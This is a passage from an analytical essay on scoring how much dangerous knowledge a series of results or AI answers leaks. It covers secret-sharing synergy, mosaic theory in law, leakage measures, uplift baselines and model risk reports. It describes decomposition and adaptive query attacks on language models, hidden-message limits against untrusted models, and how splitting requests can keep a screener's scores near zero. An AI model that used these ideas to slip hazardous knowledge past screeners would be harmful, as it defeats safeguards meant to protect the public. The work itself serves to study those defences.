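Scoring each flip against the history helps. The second coin then scores 1 bit, so the screener refuses it and the requester is left with nothing. This is better than at the lock stall, where refusing the last test still left the player well ahead.

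The score gives the screener no early warning. With a four-share secret, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and then 4 bits, so a requester with three shares has the same score as one with none. (Counting the missing shares would tell them apart, but only if the screener knew what the shares were.) Once the requester has three shares, the screener can protect the secret only by refusing the fourth. If the requester gets that share from another laboratory, the screener never sees a score above zero. The same happens if the requester already had one share from elsewhere and the screener approved the other three.

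A screener can't justify refusing a harmless result only because another result might combine with it to reveal something dangerous, since such a partner is conceivable for every harmless result. Suppose someone flips a fair coin, with heads standing for yes, and writes a note recording whether the coin matches the answer to a secret yes-or-no question. Someone who sees only the coin or only the note learns nothing about the answer, but someone who sees both can work it out.

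### A limit on total leakage

Glukhov and colleagues tried to limit total leakage without consulting the history. They had a practical reason, because a requester can put each question to a language model in a fresh conversation, and then the defence doesn't know about the earlier answers. They assume that the defence keeps the expected IIL of any single answer to at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the question and whichever of a given range of prior beliefs the requester holds. According to their composition theorem, $k$ answers together leak at most

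$$k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j$$

where $D_j$ measures how strongly the $j$-th answer depends on the earlier ones, from the point of view of someone who already knows the answer to the forbidden question.

The coins show why the second term is necessary. Here both possible answers, "match" and "differ", count as dangerous, so expected IIL equals mutual information, measured in bits using base-2 logarithms. Neither flip leaks anything alone, so $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. Someone who knows that the coins differ gives B an even chance of being tails before seeing A, and is certain of it after seeing heads on A. The dependence term is therefore 1 bit, and so is the limit, which matches what the two flips reveal. The dependence term supplies the whole bit, and a screener can't calculate it by examining answers one at a time.

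According to Glukhov and colleagues, the dependence term vanishes and the limit is $k\varepsilon$ if, given the answer to the forbidden question, the model's answers are deterministic or independent of each other. They suggest that this could hold when the model knows a single true value and all its answers follow from it.

The lock tests meet the condition because the right setting determines every result, so four tests that each leak at most 1 bit can leak at most 4 bits in total. The coins don't meet it, even though both have already landed and a truthful model would report them the same way every time, because the fact that they differ doesn't determine whether A is heads. Simple addition therefore requires more than fixed, truthful answers. The answer to the dangerous question must determine each of them, and facts that merely help someone work out that answer often don't meet this requirement.

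The theorem has a further problem when only some answers are dangerous. Its proof sums over the dangerous answers, but the last step is valid only for a sum over all answers. Suppose the example is changed so that someone flips coin A and then lays down B to match it nine times out of ten, and only "differ" is dangerous. Seeing one coin leaves the probability of "differ" at 10 per cent, so it leaks nothing. Seeing both has a 10 per cent chance of making the requester certain of "differ", an expected IIL of 0.1 × log₂ 10 = 0.33 bits. That is more than three times the theorem's maximum, the dependence term, which also counts only the dangerous answer and comes to 0.1 bits.

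A screener can correct the limit by using mutual information throughout, since mutual information covers all answers and is never smaller than expected IIL. The corrected limit is safe but loose, allowing 1 bit for this pair of coins when they actually reveal 0.47 bits.

### Compilations and mosaics in US law

Governments face the same problem with secret documents. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set rules for classifying national-security information in the United States. Section 1.7(e) let officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it revealed an additional association or relationship that met the usual standards for classification and that the individual items did not already reveal. This comes close to defining synergy in words. The provision was older than the order. When the previous order was in force, the Federation of American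 Scientists reported that the US Navy had told its classifiers to consider compilation because of the volume of data it stored and transmitted.

Other sections limited this power. An official had to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could be expected to cause, and could not classify information if there was significant doubt about the need to. The government had to own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. Basic research could not be classified unless it was clearly related to national security. The rule would therefore not have applied to much of the research that private requesters do.

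It also dealt with compilations that officials hold and can restrict. A requester who collects harmless results assembles the compilation privately, so a screener can only withhold the pieces. US agencies have also claimed the power to withhold pieces, arguing under the *mosaic theory* that an adversary could combine a harmless item with others. Just Security, a law and policy website, describes the theory as a fundamental principle of intelligence gathering, and notes that the government has invoked it increasingly since the attacks of 11 September 2001 to resist Freedom of Information Act requests. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, observes that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually offer it as an argument.

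David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, criticised that argument in a 2005 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. He said it is almost impossible to rebut an agency's claim that unknown adversaries might use a piece of information in some unknown way. Such a claim also has no natural limit, since nearly any information could become dangerous when combined with something else. He feared that agencies would use the argument when their other grounds for secrecy were weak. His worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the press and the public without examining what each might reveal. The court accepted this, remarking in its paraphrase of the government's case that it could not see the mosaic itself.

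The government also has serious reasons. Its own agencies build such mosaics: in the month of the interview, US intelligence officials launched an Open Source Center to piece together public information from ordinary sources such as foreign websites and T-shirt slogans. A foreign service could do the same. Agencies also know more than judges about which details an adversary would find useful, and explaining in public exactly how the pieces fit would help the adversary assemble them.

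Pozen agreed that courts should defer to this expertise, but thought they should still reject implausible claims. He pointed to *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, where a reporter had asked for summary statistics on search warrants that let the FBI delay notifying the target. The government replied that adversaries could study the pattern and adapt. The court made its own assessment, found the argument too weak and ordered the release. At the time of the interview, it was the only Freedom of Information case in which a mosaic claim had failed.

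Mosaic claims can be testable. The claim that one piece of information is dangerous because somebody may hold a second piece is a strong reason for secrecy if the agency can identify the second piece and offer evidence that somebody has it or could get it. Without those details, the same argument would justify withholding every piece of information. An agency could give the details to a judge in private, and a screener could give them in private to whoever reviews its refusals.

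### How often research resembles secret sharing

A single share in Shamir's scheme reveals nothing about the secret because the person dividing the secret adds random numbers that mask it exactly. There is no reason to expect experimental results to be masked this way, and scientists mostly choose experiments that they expect to be informative on their own.

Even the coin example depends on fair coins. If both coins land heads 90 per cent of the time, the chance that they differ is 18 per cent. If a requester sees heads on A, that chance falls to 10 per cent, and if they see tails, it rises to 90 per cent. One flip therefore gives 0.21 bits of information about whether the coins differ, out of the 0.68 bits that both flips give together. Researchers usually have some idea of how an experiment will turn out, so complete concealment is probably rare. A screener who scores results against the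 history should often see some progress before the last result arrives.

Exceptions occur mostly where people have added the randomness themselves. In a blinded drug trial, one file records which patients received the drug and which the placebo, and another records who recovered. Because a computer assigned the treatments at random, a reader can learn little about whether the drug works from either file alone, but can find out by combining them. Measurements on samples with coded labels are similarly hard to interpret until someone obtains the code. A requester who wanted to conceal their progress could also favour experiments whose results make sense only in combination.

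The experiments on decomposition attacks don't show how common the pattern is. Glukhov and colleagues compared the stand-in's confidence before and after a whole attack, so their scores don't show whether it rose steadily or jumped at the last answer. Recording the stand-in's confidence after every answer would be an easy way to find out.

Research is harder to control than a shared secret in one respect. Shamir points out that the owner of a secret can periodically issue new shares that don't combine with the old ones. Nobody can change the facts of nature in this way, so a result from this year's experiment will still combine with one the requester obtained ten years ago.

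## Why equal amounts of information can carry unequal danger

Even a correct total of bits doesn't show how dangerous a history of results is. In the 16-setting search, every test gives 1 bit, but the four tests raise the chance of success by 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 in turn. Computer scientists had the same problem measuring how much a program reveals about a password or other secret, and several of their measures are based on the chance of success instead of uncertainty.

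### Two programs in the wrong order

*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) compares two programs that each hold a secret number and print something about it. Suppose the number is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 65,535, so a requester starts with 16 bits of uncertainty. The first program prints the whole number if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the remainder when the number is divided by 8.

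| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2.17 bits | 3 bits |
| Average chance of guessing the number afterwards | about 1/8 | 1/8,192 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 13 bits | 3 bits |

The second program leaks more by mutual information, even though the first reveals the whole secret one time in eight. This is because mutual information is an average, which for the first program is only 2.17 bits. Revealing all 16 bits an eighth of the time contributes 2 bits, and the other 0.17 comes from revealing, the rest of the time, that the number is not a multiple of 8. As secrets get longer, the requester's chance of guessing the whole secret shrinks towards zero after the second program but stays at about 1/8 after the first.

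Smith proposes to measure the danger directly. He defines the *vulnerability* $V$ of a secret as the probability of its most likely value, which is the chance that a requester guesses it in one try. After a result the requester has new probabilities and so a new vulnerability, which Smith averages over the possible results. *Min-entropy leakage* is then

$$\log_2 \frac{V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}}$$

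The first program multiplies the chance of a correct guess by about 8,192 (13 bits), and the second multiplies it by 8 (3 bits).

Min-entropy leakage ranks the two programs correctly but doesn't distinguish between the halving tests on the lock. Each one doubles the player's chance of opening the box, so each still scores exactly 1 bit. The measure also has a limitation that Smith points out. A test of one setting and a halving test raise the average chance equally, so both score 1 bit. Yet four halving tests open the box for certain, whereas a player who has checked four single settings has only a 5/16 chance. Mutual information distinguishes the two kinds of test. Min-entropy leakage therefore better describes what a requester could do now, but mutual information is sometimes better at identifying tests that prepare for later ones.

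The restriction to one try also matters. Smith considers another program, which prints everything except the last three binary digits of the secret. Its min-entropy leakage is 13 bits, almost exactly the same as the first program's. But a requester who gets eight tries is certain to succeed after the second program, and succeeds only about one time in eight after the first. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first program may be more dangerous, because the requester knows whether they have the answer and can avoid guessing when they don't. A requester who can discard failed attempts in private is closer to having many tries.

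### What each guess is worth

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the analyst decide what counts as success. A *gain function* $g(w,x)$ states how much a requester gains by making guess $w$ when the truth is $x$. The requester's position is worth the expected gain from the best available guess:

$$V_g = \max_w \sum_x p(x)\, g(w,x)$$

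To calculate *g-leakage*, the analyst repeats the calculation after each possible result, averages the values, and takes the logarithm of the ratio as before. If the gain is 1 for the exact answer and 0 for anything else, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions assign value to a near miss, part of the secret, or success within a given number of tries.

A follow-up by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, replaces the ratio between the requester's chances of success before and after with the difference between them. In its example, a system has 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program reveals the password of one user picked at random. A requester who needs all the passwords goes from a chance of $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$. A requester who needs only one password, no matter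 whose, goes from 1/1,024 to certainty. The ratio is 1,024 in both cases, which equals 10 bits. The difference is almost zero for the first requester and about 0.999 for the second.

For the lock, the difference correctly gives the four unequal rises. When the gain is simply success, the difference is also what uplift measures. But Alvim and colleagues don't think the difference is always enough. They regard a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 as far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7, and suggest that leakage matters only when both the ratio and the difference are large. For a screener who cares about expected harm, the two rises are equally bad, since three more attempts in ten succeed either way. The ratio instead shows how much of the requester's final chance came from the results, which is nearly all of it in the first case and less than half in the second.

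### Scoring an experiment before it is run

Statistics and decision theory offer two older measures of what an experiment is worth. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed *expected information gain*, which is the mutual information between the target and the result. Ronald Howard's *value of information*, from 1966, is the expected payoff of the best decision made with the result, minus the expected payoff of the best decision made without it. By Howard's measure, a result that could never change the decision has no value, even if it carries many bits.

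Additive g-leakage is the same comparison from an attacker's side. Alvim and colleagues note that if the gain function is in money, the difference is the attacker's expected profit, which the attacker can weigh against the cost of the attack. They also show that mutual information is the special case in which the "guess" is a list of probabilities and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. So Lindley's measure gives a result the value it would have to a forecaster paid by that rule, with no extra weight for answers that could hurt somebody.

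A hazard-specific version would replace payoff with harm. The screener lists the possible results and their probabilities. For each result, the screener works out what the requester would then believe, what they would attempt, and how much harm to expect from the attempt. The score is the probability-weighted average of these expected harms, minus the harm expected without the experiment.

Suppose the box at the fair holds £160 if its right setting is between 1 and 4, and is empty otherwise, and the player knows this. The harm is the stallholder's loss. Without any test the player picks one of the first four settings and wins one time in sixteen, so the expected loss is £10. Now compare two halving tests:

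- The test of settings 1 to 8 has no effect on the expected loss. A "yes" raises it to £20 and a "no" lowers it to zero, which averages £10.
- The test of settings 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13 and 14 leaves two of the four paying settings among eight candidates, whatever the answer. The expected loss is then £20, so this test scores £10.

Both tests give 1 bit. Expected IIL, which restricts mutual information to the dangerous answers, also rates them equally, at 0.25 bits each.

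The scores depend heavily on the requester's circumstances. If a try also takes £12 worth of the player's time, a player without test results stays away and the stallholder expects to lose nothing. After a "yes" to the first test, a try is worth £20, so the player goes ahead. The first test, which was harmless when time was not counted, now raises the expected loss by £10 and the second raises it by £20, so simply learning when an attempt is worthwhile can be hazardous.

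Parts of such a score already exist. Expected IIL is a hazard-specific form of Lindley's measure, although in their experiment Glukhov and colleagues scored histories after the answers had come back. Additive g-leakage supplies the formula for a hazard-specific form of Howard's measure. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail estimates harm with and without releasing an answer, but a screener of experiments would have to average over results nobody has seen yet. The inputs are the hard part. All these formulas take the requester's beliefs as given, and a harm score also needs the requester's options and costs and the size of the damage.

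A score of this kind can also overlook the value of preparatory tests. If a player loses as much by failing as they gain by winning, a try is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above one half. The first three halving tests raise that chance to exactly one half, so Howard's measure gives them no value and assigns all of it to the fourth. The scores then look like those of a shared secret, even though each test was informative.

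One remedy is to include what a test makes possible later when assessing its danger. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* studies attackers who choose each question based on earlier answers, and computes the best finite strategy by backward induction, working from the last question back to the first. A screener could use the same method, but would have to assume which later tests the requester can get.

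### A limit for the worst case

A screener who can't supply a gain function can still ask how bad things could get. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define *maximal leakage* by the largest factor by which seeing the result can multiply the chance of correctly guessing any function of the target, including functions that involve chance. When the lists of answers and results are finite, the measure in bits is

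$$\log_2 \sum_r \max_t P(r \mid t)$$

For each possible result $r$, the formula takes the highest probability of $r$ under any candidate answer $t$. It then adds these probabilities and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum to get bits. An error-free yes-or-no test has a sum of 1 + 1 = 2, or 1 bit. A test that is right 90 per cent of the time has a sum of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, or 0.85 bits, and a coin toss unrelated to the target has a sum of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, or 0 bits.

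A series of $n$ yes-or-no results has at most $2^n$ possible outcomes, so under this limit it can multiply the requester's average chance of success by at most $2^n$. Someone who starts with a one-in-a-million chance has an average chance of at most about one in a thousand after ten results, and can't be certain of success before the twentieth. This holds for any order of tests, even when the results have synergy. The first of the two coin flips gives 0 bits about whether the coins match, but it still counts as one of the $n$ results. The starting chance must include the effect of whatever the requester has learned elsewhere.

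Alvim and colleagues prove a related bound on leaks through unexpected connections. If a requester knows of a link between a secret and an apparently unrelated fact, a program that reveals something about the fact also leaks information about the secret, but never more than the program's overall capacity to leak. They note that medical researchers keep finding new links between diet and disease, so knowing someone's favourite dish might be harmless today but not in the future. A screener who can't foresee which findings will turn out to be connected could use a bound that covers every such connection.

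This generality makes the limit very cautious. Maximal leakage assigns 1 bit to every error-free yes-or-no test that could go either way, so it can't distinguish a test that halves the possibilities from one that checks a single setting. Most laboratory results aren't yes or no. A measurement with a thousand possible readings could carry almost 10 bits, enough to turn a one-in-a-thousand chance into certainty. For an image or a large data file, the limit may be thousands of bits, too high to rule anything out.

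The limit of a factor of 2 for the test is also an average over results, so a single result can exceed it. A lucky check of one setting raises the player's chance of guessing correctly from 1/16 to 1, a factor of 16. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024), which measures leaks by the number of guesses an attacker needs, therefore includes a version for the single result that actually came out. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) applies a gain function to the chance of a correct guess, within a worst-case measure that includes maximal leakage as a special case.

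Developers can build a limit on leaked bits into an AI system. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a procedure that draws candidate outputs from several models and favours those that enough of the models could plausibly have produced. It gives no answer if it has accepted none after $R$ rounds. Kalai and colleagues prove that a response can carry at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of a message hidden by an untrusted model, or 3 bits for seven rounds. The limit applies to each prompt separately, and they acknowledge that leakage can accumulate over repeated calls. The limit also doesn't cover hazardous knowledge that all the models would openly supply.

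### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, try to turn a rate of leakage into a number of questions. They measure the mutual information $I$ between what a language model shows in reply to one query and a target property $T$. Then they claim that anyone who tolerates a probability of failure $\varepsilon$ needs at least

$$\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries. A screener would find such a minimum very useful, since it would show how many answers are safe to give.

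In their experiments, the target $T$ mostly records whether an attack succeeded, not whether the attacker gained dangerous knowledge. In one task, $T$ records whether a safety classifier flagged the model's reply as harmful. In another, it records whether the attacker recovered the model's hidden instructions, and in the third, whether the attacker recovered an article that the model had been made to unlearn. The third task comes closest to measuring regained knowledge, but its articles came from Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks.

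The theorem is also wrong as stated. If a target has two equally likely values and a query reveals which is true, the answer gives 1 bit and one query is enough. But for a failure probability of 1 per cent, the formula requires at least $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ queries, which means seven. The lock is another counterexample, because four tests of 1 bit each identify the setting without error.

The slip comes at the end of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start from Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects the chance of error with the uncertainty that remains. They establish that a requester with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ has less than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of uncertainty left, and that $N$ queries remove at most $N \times I$ bits. Together these steps show that

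$$N \times I > H(T) - \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

The paper concludes instead that $N \times I$ is at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which doesn't follow. For the two-valued target, the argument shows only that $N \times I$ exceeds −5.64, which is always true. Applying Fano's inequality more tightly gives a minimum of 0.92 bits, and one revealing answer can provide that much.

An appendix assumes that every reply is possible whatever the target's value, which would rule out the revealing answer. The theorem doesn't include this assumption, and adding it wouldn't make the formula correct. Suppose each query gives the right value 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. One answer carries 0.53 bits, so the formula requires 13 queries for an error of 1 per cent. But a majority vote over five queries brings the error down to 0.86 per cent.

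No series of answers can give more information about a target than the target's entropy, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no question. The claimed minimum grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, so it eventually exceeds the target's entropy. The paper later equates the information in $N$ answers with $N$ times the information in one. By that rule, the five noisy answers would give 2.65 bits of information about a question whose entropy is only 1 bit.

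For a target with $K$ equally likely answers, Kaneko and Baldwin also give the ordinary form of Fano's bound, which has $(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1$ in place of $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. This bound is valid. For the lock and an error of 1 per cent, it gives a minimum of 2.96 bits, and therefore at least three halving tests, while the true number is four. When $K$ is large enough, as it would be for a long hidden text, their own formula follows from Fano's bound but is weaker.

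The experimental result doesn't depend on the theorem. Kaneko and Baldwin ran automated attacks on seven models and varied what the attacker could see: the answer alone, or the answer with the model's word probabilities, its visible reasoning, or both. Attacks that adapted to earlier replies needed about a thousand queries with only the answer, about a hundred with the probabilities, and a few dozen with the reasoning. The number of queries fell as the estimated leakage rose, with slopes between −0.97 and −1.03 on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. Kaneko and Baldwin report no significant departure from −1 in the text, but their table of results has one, for DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.039). With seven models and three tasks, one such value could easily be chance.

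This is good evidence of an inverse relation for these attacks, but it can't show that the formula is correct, because any constant divided by $I$ produces a slope of −1, including the constant in the sound version of the bound. To test the term $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, an experiment would have to hold the leakage fixed and vary the tolerated failure. The theorem also concerns one fixed target behind all the answers, while in the harmful-reply task each reply succeeds or fails separately. The results therefore don't show whether knowledge of a fixed dangerous answer builds up in the same way.

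Even a correct minimum number of outputs would protect a screener only against requesters who insist on near-certainty. Smith's first program leaks an average of 2.17 bits of a 16-bit secret, yet one requester in eight learns the whole secret from the first output. Dividing 16 by 2.17 suggests that a requester would need at least eight.

The danger also depends on whether an attack can use the information it receives. Kaneko and Baldwin's other group of attacks merely rephrased their requests, without using what earlier replies had shown. The replies were just as informative as those the adaptive attacks received, but these attacks needed far more queries. Their slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so extra leakage helped them little or not at all.

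## Uplift: what the results add to what was already possible

Uplift, the increase in a requester's chance of success over the baseline, is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the results}) - P(\text{success without them})$$

The second term covers whatever the requester would do instead, including looking elsewhere. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to AI models in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, defining harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow.

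### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Suppose a requester has a 1 per cent chance of success without the results and a 4 per cent chance with them. There are three common ways to express the change.

| Form | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 4% − 1% | 3 percentage points |
| Ratio | 4% / 1% | 4 |
| Odds ratio | (4/96) / (1/99) | 4.125 |

As with leakage, expected harm depends on the difference. If 1,000 such requesters make one attempt each, the results cause 30 extra successes on average. A rise from 0.01 to 0.04 per cent is also fourfold but would cause only 0.3. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths.

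The ratio of probabilities depends on whether one counts successes or failures. When the chance of success rises from 1 to 4 per cent, the ratio is 4 for success but 0.97 for failure, whose chance falls from 99 to 96 per cent. Swapping success and failure only inverts the odds ratio, from 4.125 to 1/4.125. Its natural logarithm, 1.42, is the quantity that Bengio and colleagues' guardrail compares with its threshold. The ratio of probabilities and the odds ratio nearly agree for rare events, but for a rise from 50 to 90 per cent the first is 1.8 and the second is 9.

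Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio, partly because it has no units and so allows comparisons between different tasks. These comparisons are less reliable when trials score a plan or an answer instead of observing success, as most do, because the ratio then depends on where the scale starts. If participants with help average 20 points and the others 10, the ratio is 2. Adding ten easy points that everybody earns raises the averages to 30 and 20 and lowers the ratio to 1.5, although the help is just as good. The ratios that Vaccaro and colleagues collected from earlier studies, which run from 0.94 to 2.5, are ratios of such scores.

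If nobody can do the task without help, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that a model has given people a new capability, and want it to trigger the closest scrutiny. But the ratio is infinite whether the success rate rises from 0 to 0.1 per cent or from 0 to 90 per cent. A measured baseline of zero may also be due to chance. If people working alone have a 10 per cent chance of success, a group of ten will have no successes 35 per cent of the time.

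### Large leakage, small uplift

The lock at the fair shows how uplift differs from leakage and closeness.

| Player | Leakage | Uplift | What still separates the player from the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer who gets one halving test | 1 bit | 1/16 | 3 bits |
| An old hand who already knows the setting and gets the same test | 0 bits | 0 | Nothing |
| A newcomer who gets all four tests just before a friend would have revealed the setting | 4 bits | 0 | Nothing |
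| A newcomer who gets all four tests but isn't strong enough to turn the dial | 4 bits | 0 | The strength to turn it |

Experts often gain little from new results because they were already likely to succeed. A specialist whose chance of success rises from 90 to 91 per cent has an uplift of 1 point, while a novice whose chance rises from 1 to 4 per cent has an uplift of 3 points. The specialist is still far more likely to succeed. A screener who considers only uplift will give more attention to the novice. If the screener considers only how close each requester is to success, they may withhold results from the specialist even though those results would make hardly any difference.

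### What uplift modelling can estimate

Statisticians use the term *uplift modelling* for a narrower task: estimating how a treatment changes an outcome for a particular kind of person. A shop might use it to decide who should get a discount voucher. A model that simply predicts who will buy would send vouchers to many customers who were going to pay full price. An uplift model looks for the customers who will buy only if they get a voucher. In symbols, it estimates

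$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

Here $Y(1)$ is a person's outcome with the treatment, $Y(0)$ is the same person's outcome without it, and $X$ is the person's known characteristics. If $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\tau(x)$ is the average uplift among people with characteristics $x$.

Nobody can observe this difference for a single customer, who either gets the voucher or doesn't. Trying the other option a week later doesn't solve the problem, because the customer may have changed in the meantime. The problem is worse with knowledge, because a requester can't unlearn a result to show what they would have done without it.

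A randomised trial gets round this for groups. Chance decides who receives the treatment, so the two groups are alike on average, and the difference between their success rates estimates the average uplift. It doesn't show how many people the treatment helped, though. Suppose 40 per cent of people succeed without some results and 50 per cent succeed with them. The results may have helped 10 per cent of people and hindered nobody. They may also have helped 50 per cent and misled the 40 per cent who would have succeeded alone. Both patterns give the same two success rates, so not even an enormous trial could tell them apart. (At 1 and 4 per cent there is less room for doubt, because the share of people helped must lie between 3 and 4 per cent.)

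An average can also hide large differences between kinds of people. An average uplift of 3 points might consist of 30 points for one person in ten and nothing for the rest. An uplift model is used to find that tenth, for example by fitting one model to the people who received the treatment and another to those who didn't, then subtracting the second model's prediction from the first's. This takes a lot of data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 4 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial needs roughly 420 people in each group. Detecting that rise separately in each of ten kinds of requester would take about 8,400 people in total.

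Before applying a trial's average to one requester, a screener would need to know that the trial included people with similar skill, equipment and persistence. Asking the requester isn't enough, since one with bad intentions has reason to lie. Volunteers may also try less hard than someone determined to cause harm, and Vaccaro and colleagues think the determined user's gain is the one that matters. The trial's comparison group must have had the same alternatives as the requester. The task must also resemble the real target, but running such a trial is usually unethical. For safe substitute tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that scores on them predict scores on similar tasks. They give accounting for more than a quarter of the variation in new data as an example of a passing result.

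When the treatment is a history of experimental results, an existing trial is unlikely to have tested it, because each history is more or less unique. A new trial would have to give the same results to many other people, and if those results are dangerous in combination, this would spread the hazard the screener wants to contain.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a set of results gives a requester a 10 per cent chance of success. The requester would have had a 1 per cent chance from memory alone, 4 per cent with the open internet, and 9 per cent with the best freely available AI model. The uplift is then 9, 6 or 1 percentage points, depending on the baseline, and the results alone do not determine which baseline to use.

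The baseline for a decision about one request is what this requester would turn to after a refusal, which can be much less than everything the public could find. A published paper raises the baseline only if the requester would come across it, see why it matters and understand it. Uplift therefore depends on what the requester would have used, which can't be established just by showing that the information is "already on the internet".

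*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that uplift studies of cyber attacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear threats typically compare an AI model's output with a baseline of what a web search provides. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk in a world without language models, then adds the effect of the models.

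However, search engines now include AI answers, and AI systems write some of the pages a search finds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out that this can give the comparison group some of the AI help that only the other group should have, and that participants can also consult a chatbot at home. Both effects would make a model look less helpful than it is. Some developers therefore limit the comparison group to "2023 level online resources". This makes the comparison cleaner, but people making requests today also have newer resources.

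*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates assessments that compare a new model with a world before modern AI from those that compare it with the most risk-enabling models already available. The pre-AI baseline shows how much AI as a whole has changed the danger, while the post-AI baseline shows how much the new model changes it. Developers are inconsistent in their safety policies about which baseline they mean.

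### Beam and Kimi K3

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows how much this choice matters. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Reflection aimed to ensure that releasing it would add no risk beyond what already existed.

On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Beam answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly, the highest score among 13 open-weight models. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports that a score of 31 per cent is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field. Beam scored 30 percentage points above that mark but only 0.3 points above the next-best model, GLM-5.2. All 13 models passed the expert mark, so if Beam is compared only with other open models, nearly all of its lead over experts counts as already available.

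Reflection also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, to write a plan for a dangerous biological task. They had five hours and could consult only their assigned model. A specialist graded the written plans.

The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but nine Beam participants and eight Kimi participants scored zero. One person in the Kimi group scored 56, and without that person the group would have averaged about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the study's results are not statistically significant.

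The trial lacked a group working without an AI model, which Vaccaro and colleagues regard as a minimum requirement. It therefore can't show whether the person who scored 56 with Kimi K3 would have done well without it. The low scores limit how much uplift Beam can have given this sample, since the model can't have added more points than its users scored. But ten people are weak evidence about everyone else. One non-zero score in ten is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial is too small to establish that.

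Reflection concludes that, overall, Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". That seems plausible, given how close the models' test scores are. But the baseline includes Kimi K3 only because its developer released it, and it now includes Beam too, so the next developer can compare a new model with both. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible, but says a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, because users may later remove a model's safeguards through further training.

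### Small steps over a rising baseline

Suppose a requester's chance of success starts at 1 per cent, and ten developers release models in turn, each raising that chance by 1 percentage point over the last. A rule that allows each release to add up to 2 points would permit all ten, and the chance would rise to 11 per cent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls the use of existing models as a baseline a "slippery slope" for this reason.

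Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models when judging the risk of their own. Some of the frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues draw an analogy with aviation, where they doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers.

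The companies can reasonably reply that a decision should be judged only by the difference it makes. If a requester can get the same help from another model within a minute, a refusal prevents nothing and inconveniences everyone with a legitimate question. Anthropic and OpenAI both argued in their 2025 frameworks that stricter safeguards would do little to reduce total risk in such a case.

I think the reply is right about a single decision if its factual claim is true. Williams and colleagues explain that this claim is hard to establish because a company has to know what its rival's model can do and how well that model's safeguards work, which companies struggle to determine even for their own models. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds to them. Two models with different strengths may also help a requester more together than either could alone, which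 is another case of synergy.

Even if each developer adds little risk, the total risk can be large. In a forum discussion titled *marginal risk is bs*, one participant argued that since there are only three to ten leading developers, the risk that any one of them adds should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another disagreed, and the arithmetic supports the objection. If three developers each independently have an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total chance is 99.2 per cent. Without one of them, it is 96 per cent. Each developer therefore adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total, and can truthfully say that stopping alone would barely help.

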